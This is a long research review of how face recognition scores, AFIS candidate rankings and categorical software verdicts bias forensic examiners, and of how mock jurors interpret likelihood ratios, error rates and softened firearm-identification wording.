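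### How a resemblance becomes an identification

In October 2018 someone stole about $3,800 worth of goods from a Shinola store, and the Detroit police came to suspect a man named Robert Williams. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, reconstructed the steps for Williams's lawsuit against the city:

1. A detective sent the Michigan State Police a still from the surveillance video. It showed a large Black man whose hat left his face badly lit.
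2. Face recognition software searched a database that included driver's licence photos and returned Williams as a match.
3. The police put Williams's photo in a six-person array and showed it to a security worker. She had not been at the store and knew the thief only from the video.
4. She had already heard that face recognition had produced a suspect. She compared the photos with a still from the video for seven minutes and picked Williams.

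Kovera, a psychologist, found no other specific evidence linking Williams to the theft. The case file now contained a positive identification by a person, but no one had examined anything except Williams's resemblance to a man in a dark picture.

An examiner working alone in a laboratory can also turn a graded score into a categorical conclusion. Suppose software gives two fingerprints a likelihood ratio of 200. The examiner was leaning towards "inconclusive" but takes the number as confirmation of a match and reports an "identification". A ratio of 200 alone is far too weak to justify that conclusion.

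### Scores assigned at random

Automation bias is the tendency to rely so heavily on a machine's output that it replaces a person's own judgement instead of adding to it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested for it at Towson University with 149 US adults recruited through an online research platform.

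Each participant compared a surveillance image of an armed robber with photographs of three men. The researchers had found the men, all presumably innocent, through reverse image searches, but presented them as if face recognition software had picked them out. They randomly assigned each photograph a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated how similar each man looked to the robber, from 1 to 7, and then said which of them, if any, was the robber.

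| Score shown | Mean similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the robber when it came with a higher score. But the scores did not change whom they picked, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Of the 149 participants, 110 identified one of the men, and they divided their choices almost evenly.

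Oddly, the ratings moved but the choices didn't. Some participants may have echoed the score when they had to give their own number. All three scores were also high, and a choice between 98 and 40 might have gone differently. The participants weren't very attentive either, since only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had just seen.

The ratings still matter for forensic reports, because an examiner who reports "strong support" is also making a graded judgement. Automation bias could distort that judgement even if the examiner's identifications stayed the same. Similarly, in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, labels of "same" or "different" changed how confident volunteers were about pairs of faces, but not how well they told the faces apart. The volunteers said they trusted computers more than people at this task, yet a label had the same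 effect whether it came from a computer or a person.

In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random biographical details, which did affect the choices. Among the participants who identified someone, 51.2% picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 22.6% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The two tasks can't show that biographical details influence choices more than scores do, because the first task used only white faces, the second used only Black faces, and most participants were white.

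### What this says about professionals

Lay participants are reasonably similar to many of the people who run face searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. The specialists who compare faces for court are quite different from lay participants, because they are more accurate and more cautious. Neither quality makes a person immune to bias, however. In the only direct comparison that Stewart and Kukucka found, misleading information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

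The best evidence about professionals comes from fingerprint work. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) inserted altered search results into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. The examiners received 3,680 lists of 15 candidate prints each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. A search system normally puts the most similar print first. The researchers moved the matching print to the top, near the top, near the bottom or to the bottom of some lists, and left it out of others.

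Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down, and the position of the correct print affected how often they missed it. This may be because examiners expect the answer to be at the top, where it usually is. The scores themselves had no effect, according to an earlier report on the experiment, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011). So the number beside a candidate didn't change whom people identified in either experiment.

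### When the machine gives a verdict

Many systems also apply a threshold to the score and display a decision. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 lay people pairs of faces for 2 to 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw an algorithm's decision ("same" or "different"), and then gave a final answer. They knew the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time.

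The algorithm's help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But when the algorithm was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces. People who had been guessing switched to its wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for people who had felt sure.

They also relied on it too little, overruling many of its correct decisions. If they erred at the same rate on same-person and different-person pairs, their final answer of "same person" had a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. The same answer from the algorithm had a ratio of 12, so a court that heard only from the assisted human would have received weaker evidence than the algorithm provided.

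Categorical output seems to mislead users more than graded output does. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw the system's similarity score with people who saw only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups, but those who saw only the label leaned further towards "match" and so missed more of the pairs that showed different people. They also adjusted their confidence as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones, whereas people who saw the score were more careful near the threshold. The groups took part in separate, consecutive experiments, and nine pairs in ten were true matches, so the size of the effect may not carry over to casework.

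### Counting one finding twice

Suppose face software gives a ratio of 100 for "same person", and an examiner then testifies that the two images show the same person. A court might treat these as two findings that confirm each other, but whether it should depends on whether the examiner knew the software's result when comparing the images.

Say that, working alone, the examiner answers "same person" for 80% of same-person pairs and 4% of different-person pairs, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2,000, but this is correct only if the examiner's errors are unrelated to the software's. The general rule is:

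**combined ratio = ratio for the score × P(opinion | score, same person) / P(opinion | score, different people)**

The last fraction measures how much the opinion adds once the score is known. The table gives its value for three invented examiners, all looking at pairs with this score. The last column assumes prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

| How the examiner works | Says "same", same-person pairs | Says "same", different-person pairs | Combined ratio | Resulting probability |
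|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees the score, and makes unrelated errors | 80% | 4% | 2,000 | 67% |
| Sees the score and leans towards it | 95% | 50% | 190 | 16% |
| Always agrees with a score this high | 100% | 100% | 100 | 9% |

The third examiner adds nothing to the software's finding, so a court that multiplied 100 by 20 would count that finding twice and overstate the evidence twentyfold. Stewart and Kukucka warn of the same error with other evidence. If a suspect's criminal record affects an examiner's comparison, a jury that also hears about the record may count it twice.

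Even an examiner who never sees the score may not be fully independent of the machine, since a good lookalike could lead both to the same error. The evidence is thin and contradictory. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) included 7 different-person pairs, and those that people rated most alike tended to be the ones neural networks rated least alike. Mueller and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction across 16 such pairs.

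A photo array built around a suspect found by face search has the same flaw, because the search picked him for his resemblance to the culprit and the police usually choose the other photos in some other way. He may therefore be the best likeness in the array even if he is innocent. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike as readily as the culprit, the pick has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Searches the court never hears about

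Face searches start many US prosecutions without becoming trial evidence. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, Rouse argues that prosecutors have hidden the software's role by presenting only the human identification that followed the search. He estimates that US police use face recognition in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year. He found three appellate decisions that examined the technology in the 24 years after a Florida sheriff's office first adopted it, and none assessed its reliability.

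One of his examples is Porcha Woodruff. In February 2023, software found some similarity between her photograph and a person in a surveillance video of a carjacking in Detroit. Detectives put her picture in a photo line-up and a witness chose it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not. The police arrested her in front of her children, she spent 11 hours in jail, and the case collapsed after a month.

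The usual defence of this practice is that a search result is only a lead. A Maryland appeals court took that view in *Geiger v. State* (2017), reasoning that reliability "does not matter" when the computerised identification is not itself evidence. That is reasonable if the police then find independent evidence, such as stolen goods in the suspect's home, but much less so if the only confirmation is another person's opinion that the two faces look alike. Kovera cites studies of nearly 17,000 real eyewitnesses in which almost 40% of positive identifications were of line-up members the police knew to be innocent.

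Recent lawsuits allege that some police skip even the line-up. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police treated a facial recognition search result as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

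In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That rule might not have protected Woodruff, because the police could have argued that the witness's choice corroborated the match. Court rules separately govern whether prosecutors must disclose the search.

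### Combining separate answers

None of this is a reason for examiners to avoid algorithms. Towler and colleagues tested forensic examiners, laboratories, neural networks and "super-recognisers" (people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces) on 20 difficult face comparisons.

| Who answered | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Novices | 76.2% |
| Neural networks | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 88.0% |
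| Forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, answering as groups | 97.4% |

The researchers then averaged the answers of small groups. Mixed groups of human experts and networks scored between 92% and 99%, and almost always beat all-human or all-network groups. An earlier study similarly found that one examiner combined with the best algorithm gave the most accurate results. David White, who worked on both studies, told Medical Xpress (2018) that courts commonly hear from just one examiner, which is a problem because examiners vary so much.

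Hua's participants did worse than their algorithm, while these mixed groups usually did better than any of their members. Expertise explains part of the difference. But Hua's participants also had to decide how far to trust the machine, whereas Towler and her colleagues collected separate answers and combined them arithmetically.

The figures for mixed groups are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best networks using the same 20 comparisons. A laboratory would also have to calibrate the combined score before reporting it as a strength of support. P. Jonathon Phillips, who led the earlier study, told Criminal Legal News that there was interest in having examiners explain in their reports and testimony how they had combined their own judgments with the machine's scores.

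### Hiding, shuffling and recording first

Stewart and Kukucka's most cautious proposal is to hide scores and biographical details from the examiner and shuffle the candidates. The case for hiding criminal records is strong, because an examiner doesn't need them to compare faces and the records changed people's choices in the experiment. The case for hiding scores rests more on the risk of double counting than on proof that scores cause false identifications. A laboratory that hides the score should also hide the machine's decision, because a bare "match" seems worse than a number.

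Shuffling the candidates hides a useful ranking, so the examiner has to give every candidate the same attention. Misses are already more common than false identifications. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, cite an FBI study in which examiners wrongly excluded the true source 7.5% of the time and made false identifications 0.1% of the time. Shuffling would stop the software's ranking from steering false identifications towards the top-ranked candidate, but nobody has shown that it would reduce their total number. In 2023 the Dutch national police, whose system Gibb and Riemen describe, were considering both hiding scores and shuffling, but wanted more research first.

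The Dutch police already make examiners analyse the crime-scene mark before they see the candidate's print, which guards against working backwards from the clearer print. After a colleague reports a hit, two more examiners compare the prints without seeing each other's work. They can still infer that someone found the pair promising, because it reached this stage. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who had died before the crime. If an examiner picks one, the laboratory can count the error.

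The most useful remedy for a court is to record the examiner's judgement before the examiner sees the software's result, which takes little extra work. Hua's experiment used this order. People still adopted the algorithm's errors, but their original answers were on record, so the researchers could see who had changed their minds and in which direction. An examiner's first answer can be combined with the software's ratio if tests show how often the two make the same mistakes. A revised answer already reflects the software's finding, so a court that receives it should not count the score again.

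## Do jurors understand likelihood ratios?

Even if a laboratory calibrates its software and records the examiner's opinion before the score appears, its report may not inform jurors who don't know how to use a phrase like "200 times more probable". Researchers have studied this since at least 1996, mostly by giving volunteers a short account of a trial and asking how likely the defendant is to be guilty. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which participants saw numerical likelihood ratios. Participants usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, but far less weight than Bayes' rule requires. No way of presenting the ratio was clearly better than the others.

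### Three measures of understanding

Suppose a juror in the burglary case thinks, before hearing about the shoe mark, that the odds are 1 to 100 that the defendant's shoe made it. The examiner reports a ratio of 200, which should raise the odds to 2 to 1. The juror instead settles on 1 to 20, and has therefore treated the evidence as if its ratio were 5. This is the juror's effective likelihood ratio:

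**effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds**

Most of the research uses one or more of three measures:

- **Sensitivity:** stronger evidence moves people further than weaker evidence.
- **Orthodoxy:** people move as far as Bayes' rule says, so the effective ratio is close to the stated one.
- **Coherence:** people avoid logical errors, such as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Sensitivity is the easiest criterion to satisfy. A juror who treats a ratio of 200 as 5 and a ratio of 20,000 as 8 is sensitive to the difference but far from orthodox.

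### A slope or a step?

Eleven of the 17 papers measured sensitivity, and most of those found it, whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability or a phrase such as "strong support". Slides from NIST describe the sensitivity in this research as "broad (rather than precise)".

Jurors may distinguish likelihood ratios only very broadly. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort them into two groups, weak and strong, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Most experiments compared only two ratios, one on each side of that boundary, so they would have found sensitivity whether or not people make finer distinctions.

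The few experiments with more ratios mostly fit this idea. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested undergraduates and online volunteers. A ratio of 450 changed their beliefs more than 4.5 did, but 495,000 changed them no more than 450. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, used five ratios. Morrison and colleagues interpret the results as showing that participants rated 5 and 55 about equally, and the three ratios from 550 upwards about equally but higher. Ribeiro and her colleagues found a shallow upward trend in the same answers, so the step between low and high ratios remains a hypothesis.

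If jurors really are insensitive to the size of a likelihood ratio, they would treat ratios of 500 and 500,000 alike. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 500 gives a probability of about 5%, while a ratio of 500,000 gives about 98%.

### A million that counts as less than ten

Nine papers compared effective ratios with stated ones. With one possible exception, the average effective ratio was weaker than the stated one, usually by a wide margin. When the stated ratio was a million, the median effective ratio was often below ten. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a ratio of a million gives a probability of about 99%, while a ratio of ten gives about 0.1%.

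Participants also heavily underweighted smaller ratios. In a 2021 experiment by Bali, a stated ratio of 100 had a median effective ratio below 10 in every format. Nance and Morris, who tested former jurors and people from jury pools, presented a ratio of 25 and got medians between 4.5 and 9. Some participants received a chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones, which should have made the arithmetic unnecessary, but their medians were no better, at 4.1 to 5.4. In Nance and Morris's later experiment, with a ratio in the thousands, the median was 7 with or without a chart.

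Some of the shortfall comes from the way researchers collect answers. If participants must give a whole percentage between 1 and 99, the largest effective ratio they can show is 9,801, by moving from 1% to 99%. Someone who starts at 50% can show at most 99. A participant who fully accepted a ratio of a million would therefore seem to have ignored most of it.

### DNA on a tap, a shoe print on a floor

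Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, directly tested the effect of the answer scale. They recruited 541 American adults online to read about a man accused of sexually assaulting a woman in her home. They first described the forensic test as inconclusive, then asked participants to suppose that it had linked the defendant to DNA on a bathroom tap or to a shoe print on a waxed floor.

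The expert expressed the strength of the link as a random-match probability, a likelihood ratio or a phrase. That strength was either 100 ("moderate support") or a million ("very strong support"). About half of the participants wrote their own figures for the odds of guilt. The rest ticked a box on a 17-step scale, on which each step except the two at the ends changed the odds roughly tenfold.

People who ticked a box treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were between 10 and 100. The median effective ratio was 1.5 among those who wrote their own odds. It may be easier to tick "999,999 chances in 1 million" than to come up with such a number. Morrison and colleagues warn that people who ticked a box may not have understood the evidence any better. They may have picked a position on the list without paying much attention to the numbers beside it.

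People who wrote odds gave more weight to the stronger DNA evidence in every format, but they did so for the shoe print only when the expert gave a random-match probability. The table shows their average effective ratios, after the researchers limited the influence of extreme answers.

| How the expert described the shoe print | Stated strength of 100 | Stated strength of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
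| Random-match probability | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Phrase | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The drop from 4.4 to 1.3 could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise. This counts against a simple step between 100 and 450, because the two strengths lie on opposite sides of it. Participants may not have believed that a shoe print could have a likelihood ratio of a million, though it isn't clear why a random-match probability of 1 in a million persuaded them when the equivalent ratio did not.

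### How much discounting is reasonable?

A juror has good reasons not to accept a ratio of a million at face value. In Thompson and Newman's case, the expert admitted under cross-examination that the figure covered only coincidence. A laboratory error or planted evidence could also have incriminated an innocent man. If C, L and F are the probabilities of a coincidental match, a laboratory error and a frame-up, their model gives the ratio a juror should use:

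**likelihood ratio = 1 / [F + C(1 − F) + L(1 − C)(1 − F)]**

Suppose C is 1 in a million, but the juror thinks L and F are each 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then about 500. A juror who lowers the ratio from a million to 500 for this reason has understood the evidence.

Thompson and Newman asked participants to estimate all three risks and calculated the ratio that each person's estimates justified. On the tick-box scale, people gave DNA about as much weight as their estimates justified, but gave the shoe print roughly 30 times too little. Among those who wrote odds, the median justified ratio was 98, but the actual median was 1.5. Doubts about laboratories and police therefore explain only part of the discount.

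People's views of a forensic method also affected how they interpreted the number. When the expert said that 1 person in 100 would match the DNA, participants on average estimated the chance of a coincidental match at just under 1 in 1,000, which made the evidence seem stronger than the expert had said it was. Thompson and Newman suspect that television and news reports give DNA a credibility that shoe prints lack.

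### When weak support backfires

Martire and her co-authors found that people sometimes treat weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence, rather than just undervaluing it. Researchers call this the weak-evidence effect. When the expert gave a ratio of 4.5, participants thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. When the expert described the same strength of evidence as "weak or limited" support for the prosecution, they thought him less likely to be guilty than before. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, more than half of the participants made this mistake.

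In a 2014 follow-up, Martire's group tried four ways of presenting a ratio of 5.5:

| What participants saw | Share who showed the weak-evidence effect |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 64% |
| A mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| The phrase, with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| The number | 13% |

Printing the whole scale halved the rate, presumably because it shows that "weak" evidence still supports the prosecution. Giving the number lowered the rate even more. Some of the remaining 13% may not have been paying attention, which is always a risk with online volunteers.

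Jurors may be committing a variant of the prosecutor's fallacy, in which they take "weak support for the prosecution's proposition" to mean that the proposition is improbable and conclude that the defence's must be probable. They may also expect forensic evidence to be powerful, and so count "weak support" against the prosecution. The effect seems to occur only when the weak evidence favours the prosecution. In the second of the 2013 experiments, "weak or limited" support for the defence did not make people think the defendant more likely to be guilty.

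This is a practical problem because automated tools for signatures, phone records and authorship often produce ratios below 10. An expert who reports such a result only as "weak support" may persuade jurors of the opposite.

### Does an explanation help?

Almost all of these experiments gave people a ratio without explaining it, and nearly all presented it in writing. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) instead showed participants a video of an expert testifying about a voice comparison. The expert reported a ratio of either 30 or 3,000. Some participants also heard the expert explain what a likelihood ratio is and how to use it.

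Many participants began with even odds. From that starting point, the prosecutor's fallacy gives the correct answer, so we can't tell from their answers whether they committed it. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) defines the fallacy, for likelihood ratios, as assuming prior odds of 1.

In Cuellar's example, adapted from a real murder case, police found a zip pull in the defendant's garden that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. Cuellar guesses that about 1 in 100 of the state's 505 million zip pulls were of this type. The likelihood ratio is then 101, but if nothing else links the garden to the jacket, the posterior odds that the pull came from the jacket are only about 1 to 5 million.

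These are the results of the video experiment once the ambiguous answers are set aside:

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Used the ratio as Bayes' rule requires | 7 of 232 (3%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave the answer the prosecutor's fallacy predicts | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Even with the explanation, the fallacy was more than four times as common as the correct answer. Thompson and colleagues did not consider the small differences between the groups convincing evidence that the explanation had helped.

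But this was only one explanation, and it wasn't ideal. It used an example ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case, and its first worked example started from even odds, which may have encouraged the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing an explanation that uses the actual ratio and avoids even odds.

### How common is the prosecutor's fallacy?

Estimates of how many participants commit the fallacy range from 2% to 93%, mostly because researchers have used two different methods. Some ask participants for their own probabilities or odds and count the answers that the fallacy would produce. Others show participants a sentence that contains the fallacy and ask whether it correctly interprets what the expert said.

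| Experiment | Method | After a likelihood ratio | After a random-match probability | After a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris | Own answer | 8% | 2% | Not tested |
| Thompson and colleagues | Own answer | 13% to 17% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Thompson and Newman | Judging a sentence | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali (2021) | Judging a sentence | 93% | 74% | 84% |

The high figures may partly reflect careless reading. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 91% of people who had heard a likelihood ratio accepted a sentence of the form "it is 100 times more likely that the DNA came from Brian Kelly", compared with 18% of those who had heard a phrase. People seem to have agreed with whatever sounded like the testimony. On average, they rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7.

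The low figures are therefore the better guide to what jurors do unprompted. But if 15% of jurors commit the fallacy independently, a jury of twelve has an 86% chance of including at least one who does. The high figures are relevant to closing speeches, when a lawyer may offer the jury this kind of sentence. Most jurors would probably not notice that it differs from what the expert said.

The defendant's fallacy is also common. Nearly half of Thompson and Newman's participants accepted it, and 28% accepted both fallacies. Of those who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy, 32% voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defendant's fallacy. The fallacies may have influenced these votes, but some people may have decided first and then agreed with whichever statement supported their decision.

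### Showing jurors the examiner's track record

Ribeiro and colleagues tried replacing the ratio with a record of examiners' right and wrong answers. In their first experiment, 738 people, nearly all in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. One group read a likelihood ratio. The other read that the examiner had declared a match and was told how examiners had performed in a test. At the highest level, examiners had been right about 99 of 100 matching pairs and 99 of 100 non-matching pairs.

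Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the print was to belong to the defendant. These ratings rose much more steeply with the track record than with the ratio. Ratings of guilt rose with the track record but not significantly with the ratio. Ribeiro and her co-authors conclude that track records produce "better calibrated" judgements, by which they mean ones that follow the strength of the evidence more closely.

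However, the comparison favoured the track record. The table gives the correct rating at each level for someone who starts from even odds, assuming examiners were equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

| Track record shown | Correct rating | Likelihood ratio shown | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 50 | 5 | 83 |
| 63% right | 63 | 55 | 98 |
| 75% right | 75 | 550 | 99.8 |
| 88% right | 88 | 5,500 | 99.98 |
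| 99% right | 99 | 550,000 | Almost 100 |

Someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly from even prior odds would also have shown a much steeper rise with the track record than with the ratios. In that case, people could get the right rating by copying the percentage they had just read. From much lower prior odds, the ratios should have produced the steeper rise, but the experiment didn't measure people's prior odds. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the levels in the two formats aren't equivalent.

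Their second experiment, with 499 people, is more persuasive. With only a ratio of 5.5 million, the average rating was 84. Adding a track record of 63% correct lowered it to 66, close to the 63 that people gave when they saw only the track record. The drop was sensible, because a declared match can't have a likelihood ratio anywhere near 5.5 million if examiners wrongly declare a match for 37 of every 100 non-matching pairs.

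In a 1995 experiment, by contrast, telling people that the laboratory made an error once in 1,000 cases or once in 50 did not change their verdicts. Those participants received the error rate in a single sentence, while Ribeiro's read how many pairs the examiners had compared and how many they got wrong. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, offers some support for using such counts, since it found that counts of patients improved clinicians' estimates. It also found that clinicians understood likelihood ratios less well than other measures of a test's accuracy, perhaps because they rarely use them.

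A track record such as "99 out of 100" suits an examiner who declares a match better than it suits software that reports a likelihood ratio. For likelihood ratios, Morrison and colleagues want future experiments to present Cllr and Tippett plots instead. Those are the right measures, but they seem much harder for a juror to use than a track record.

### Misunderstanding or disbelief?

If an expert states a likelihood ratio of 200 and a juror's effective ratio is 5, the juror may have misunderstood the number or distrusted it. In the video experiment, participants who had a higher opinion of the testimony gave the ratio more weight. If Lund and Iyer are right that jurors needn't adopt an expert's ratio, a gap between the stated and effective ratios isn't necessarily a mistake.

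Trust can also depend on things that have little to do with the strength of the evidence. In three studies of mock jurors reported in *The Message or the Messenger*, participants who found the expert's explanation more satisfying were more likely to reach verdicts in line with the testimony. When the researchers made the explanation more satisfying without changing the expert's conclusion, participants credited the expert with more expertise.

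To separate misunderstanding from disbelief, Morrison and colleagues suggest asking participants for their own odds, and then asking what the odds would be if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's likelihood ratio. They also want researchers to ask about the source of the trace. Seven of the 17 papers asked about guilt, but a juror can accept that the defendant's shoe made the mark while doubting that he was the burglar.

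The format of a conclusion may matter less in a complete report than in a short extract. According to *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, Bali and Martire gave people a complete expert report and found that the conclusion's format had no significant effect on how they assessed it.

Every experiment in the 17 papers also collected individual answers, whereas jurors deliberate together. Discussion might correct a juror who has mistaken "weak support" for one side as support for the other, or it might let one confident juror spread the prosecutor's fallacy to the others.

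## Does the form of the conclusion change what jurors and judges decide?

Jurors may vote sensibly without being able to use a likelihood ratio, or understand one without being swayed by it, so researchers have also tested whether the wording of a conclusion changes how mock jurors vote. In the largest experiments, which concerned firearms, mock jurors convicted at about the same rate however the examiner phrased a match, except that "cannot exclude" clearly lowered convictions. Police officers, lawyers and judges see far more forensic reports than jurors do, but they also misread them, especially the categorical ones.

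### Softer words for a match

US judges who doubt firearms identification often admit the testimony but restrict its wording. According to Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, some judges let the examiner say only that the bullet "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun. Others require the phrase "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", or let the examiner say only that the gun "cannot be excluded". These rulings assume that jurors give a milder phrase less weight.

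*Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) tested that assumption. In its first experiment, 1,420 people read a synopsis of a criminal case in which a firearms examiner gave one of seven conclusions. Five were matches stated in stronger or weaker terms, and the other two were "inconclusive" and "cannot be excluded". Compared with an inconclusive result, a match tripled the rate of guilty verdicts and "cannot be excluded" doubled it. The way the examiner phrased a match made no difference to the rate.

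Even the doubling may have been reasonable. Pompedda and his co-authors reused the same testimony, and they quote the examiner in the "cannot be excluded" version as also reporting "some agreement" between the marks, suggesting that the same tool had made them. Jurors in that group therefore heard some evidence against the defendant, whereas they would have learned almost nothing from "cannot exclude" alone.

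Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, tried another phrase that courts have used to rein in examiners. An Illinois judge summarised the results in a ruling, which Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) quotes:

| What the examiner said about the defendant's gun | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
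| Identified it as the source | 47.3% |
| The marks were "consistent with" it | 47.6% |
| Could not exclude it | 32.7% |

Saying that the marks on a bullet are "consistent with" a gun means almost the same as saying that the gun can't be excluded, since each implies the other. Yet the first wording produced as many convictions as an outright identification, while the second produced about 15 percentage points fewer. Perhaps the word "exclude" reminds people that other guns are possible, while they take "consistent with" to mean "match". The form of a conclusion therefore does change verdicts, but not in proportion to what the words mean.

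Jurors who ignore the softened wording of a match may be reasoning sensibly from what they've been told. They can tell that the examiner compared the bullets and thinks they came from the same gun. Nobody has told them that a judge chose the wording because the science is weak. If a court wants jurors to give the evidence less weight, it probably has to tell them why.

The judge in the Illinois case, *State v. Kimberley* (2025), went further and barred the examiner's identification altogether, but allowed the prosecution to show that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre. The judge relied partly on this experiment, and partly on the examiners' subjective methods and the lack of a conclusive error rate.

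A judge who believes that cautious wording will fix the problem with an opinion may admit one they would otherwise have excluded. Garrett and his co-authors did not identify this risk in 2020, when they saw no downside to cautious wording because it at least prevents overstatement.

### Numbers and error rates

In a 2018 experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, summarised by Rogers and Vanderplas, mock jurors read fingerprint testimony in FRStat's wording, with likelihood ratios ranging from 10 to 100,000. Their estimates of how likely the defendant was to be the source of the prints did not differ significantly across that range, although a likelihood ratio should give jurors more information than a choice of phrases.

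Treating likelihood ratios of 10 and 100,000 alike would be a serious error if jurors started from low prior odds. From prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of 0.1% and a ratio of 100,000 gives 91%. From even odds, the probabilities are 91% and 99.999%, a difference that an experiment could easily miss. The result fits the earlier evidence that jurors distinguish ratios only crudely, but it doesn't prove that they ignore the number.

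Courts can also tell jurors how often examiners make mistakes. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 900 people a written trial about a convenience store robbery, in which a single piece of evidence linked the defendant to the crime. The researchers varied three things:

- The evidence was a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison.
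- The expert gave a categorical identification or a likelihood ratio.
- The jury instructions were generic or included an error rate.

People convicted less often on voice evidence than on fingerprints. Telling them the error rate lowered convictions when the expert had identified a fingerprint, but not when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio or when the evidence was a voice.

The result for voices makes some sense, because people who already distrust a method have less to learn from hearing that it can fail. The result for likelihood ratios is more worrying. Suppose software gives a ratio of 100,000 that accounts only for coincidental resemblance, and the laboratory wrongly links two prints once in 1,000 cases. A juror should then use a ratio of about 990, according to Thompson and Newman's formula, leaving out the possibility of a frame-up. The error rate matters at least as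 much here as it does for an identification. Jurors who heard the ratio may have already discounted it somewhat for mistakes, but they seem unlikely to have discounted it a hundredfold.

An instruction also has to state a particular error rate. Several large studies of firearms examiners found false positive rates below 1%, while the commercial test that Scurich and Albright examined found a rate of nearly 20% on a harder set of bullets. If examiners correctly identify 80% of same-source pairs, an identification has a likelihood ratio of at least 80 at the first rate but only about 4 at the second. A judge who picks one rate for the jury therefore largely decides how strong the evidence is.

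Admitting that errors happen can make an expert more persuasive. Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, describe three experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer of Arizona State University. Schweitzer showed jury-eligible adults a filmed trial and had them deliberate. In one experiment, the expert's concession that the analysis might contain errors lowered the value jurors gave to bite-mark evidence but raised the credibility of fingerprint evidence. Schweitzer suspects that jurors already trusted fingerprints, so they may have taken the admission as a sign of honesty.

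In another of the experiments, the possibility that there was evidence in the defendant's favour did not sway jurors at first, but its influence grew as they deliberated. By the end it counted as much as the expert's experience. Surveys of individual jurors may therefore understate how much weight a jury would give to a weakness in the evidence, at least if a juror raises it.

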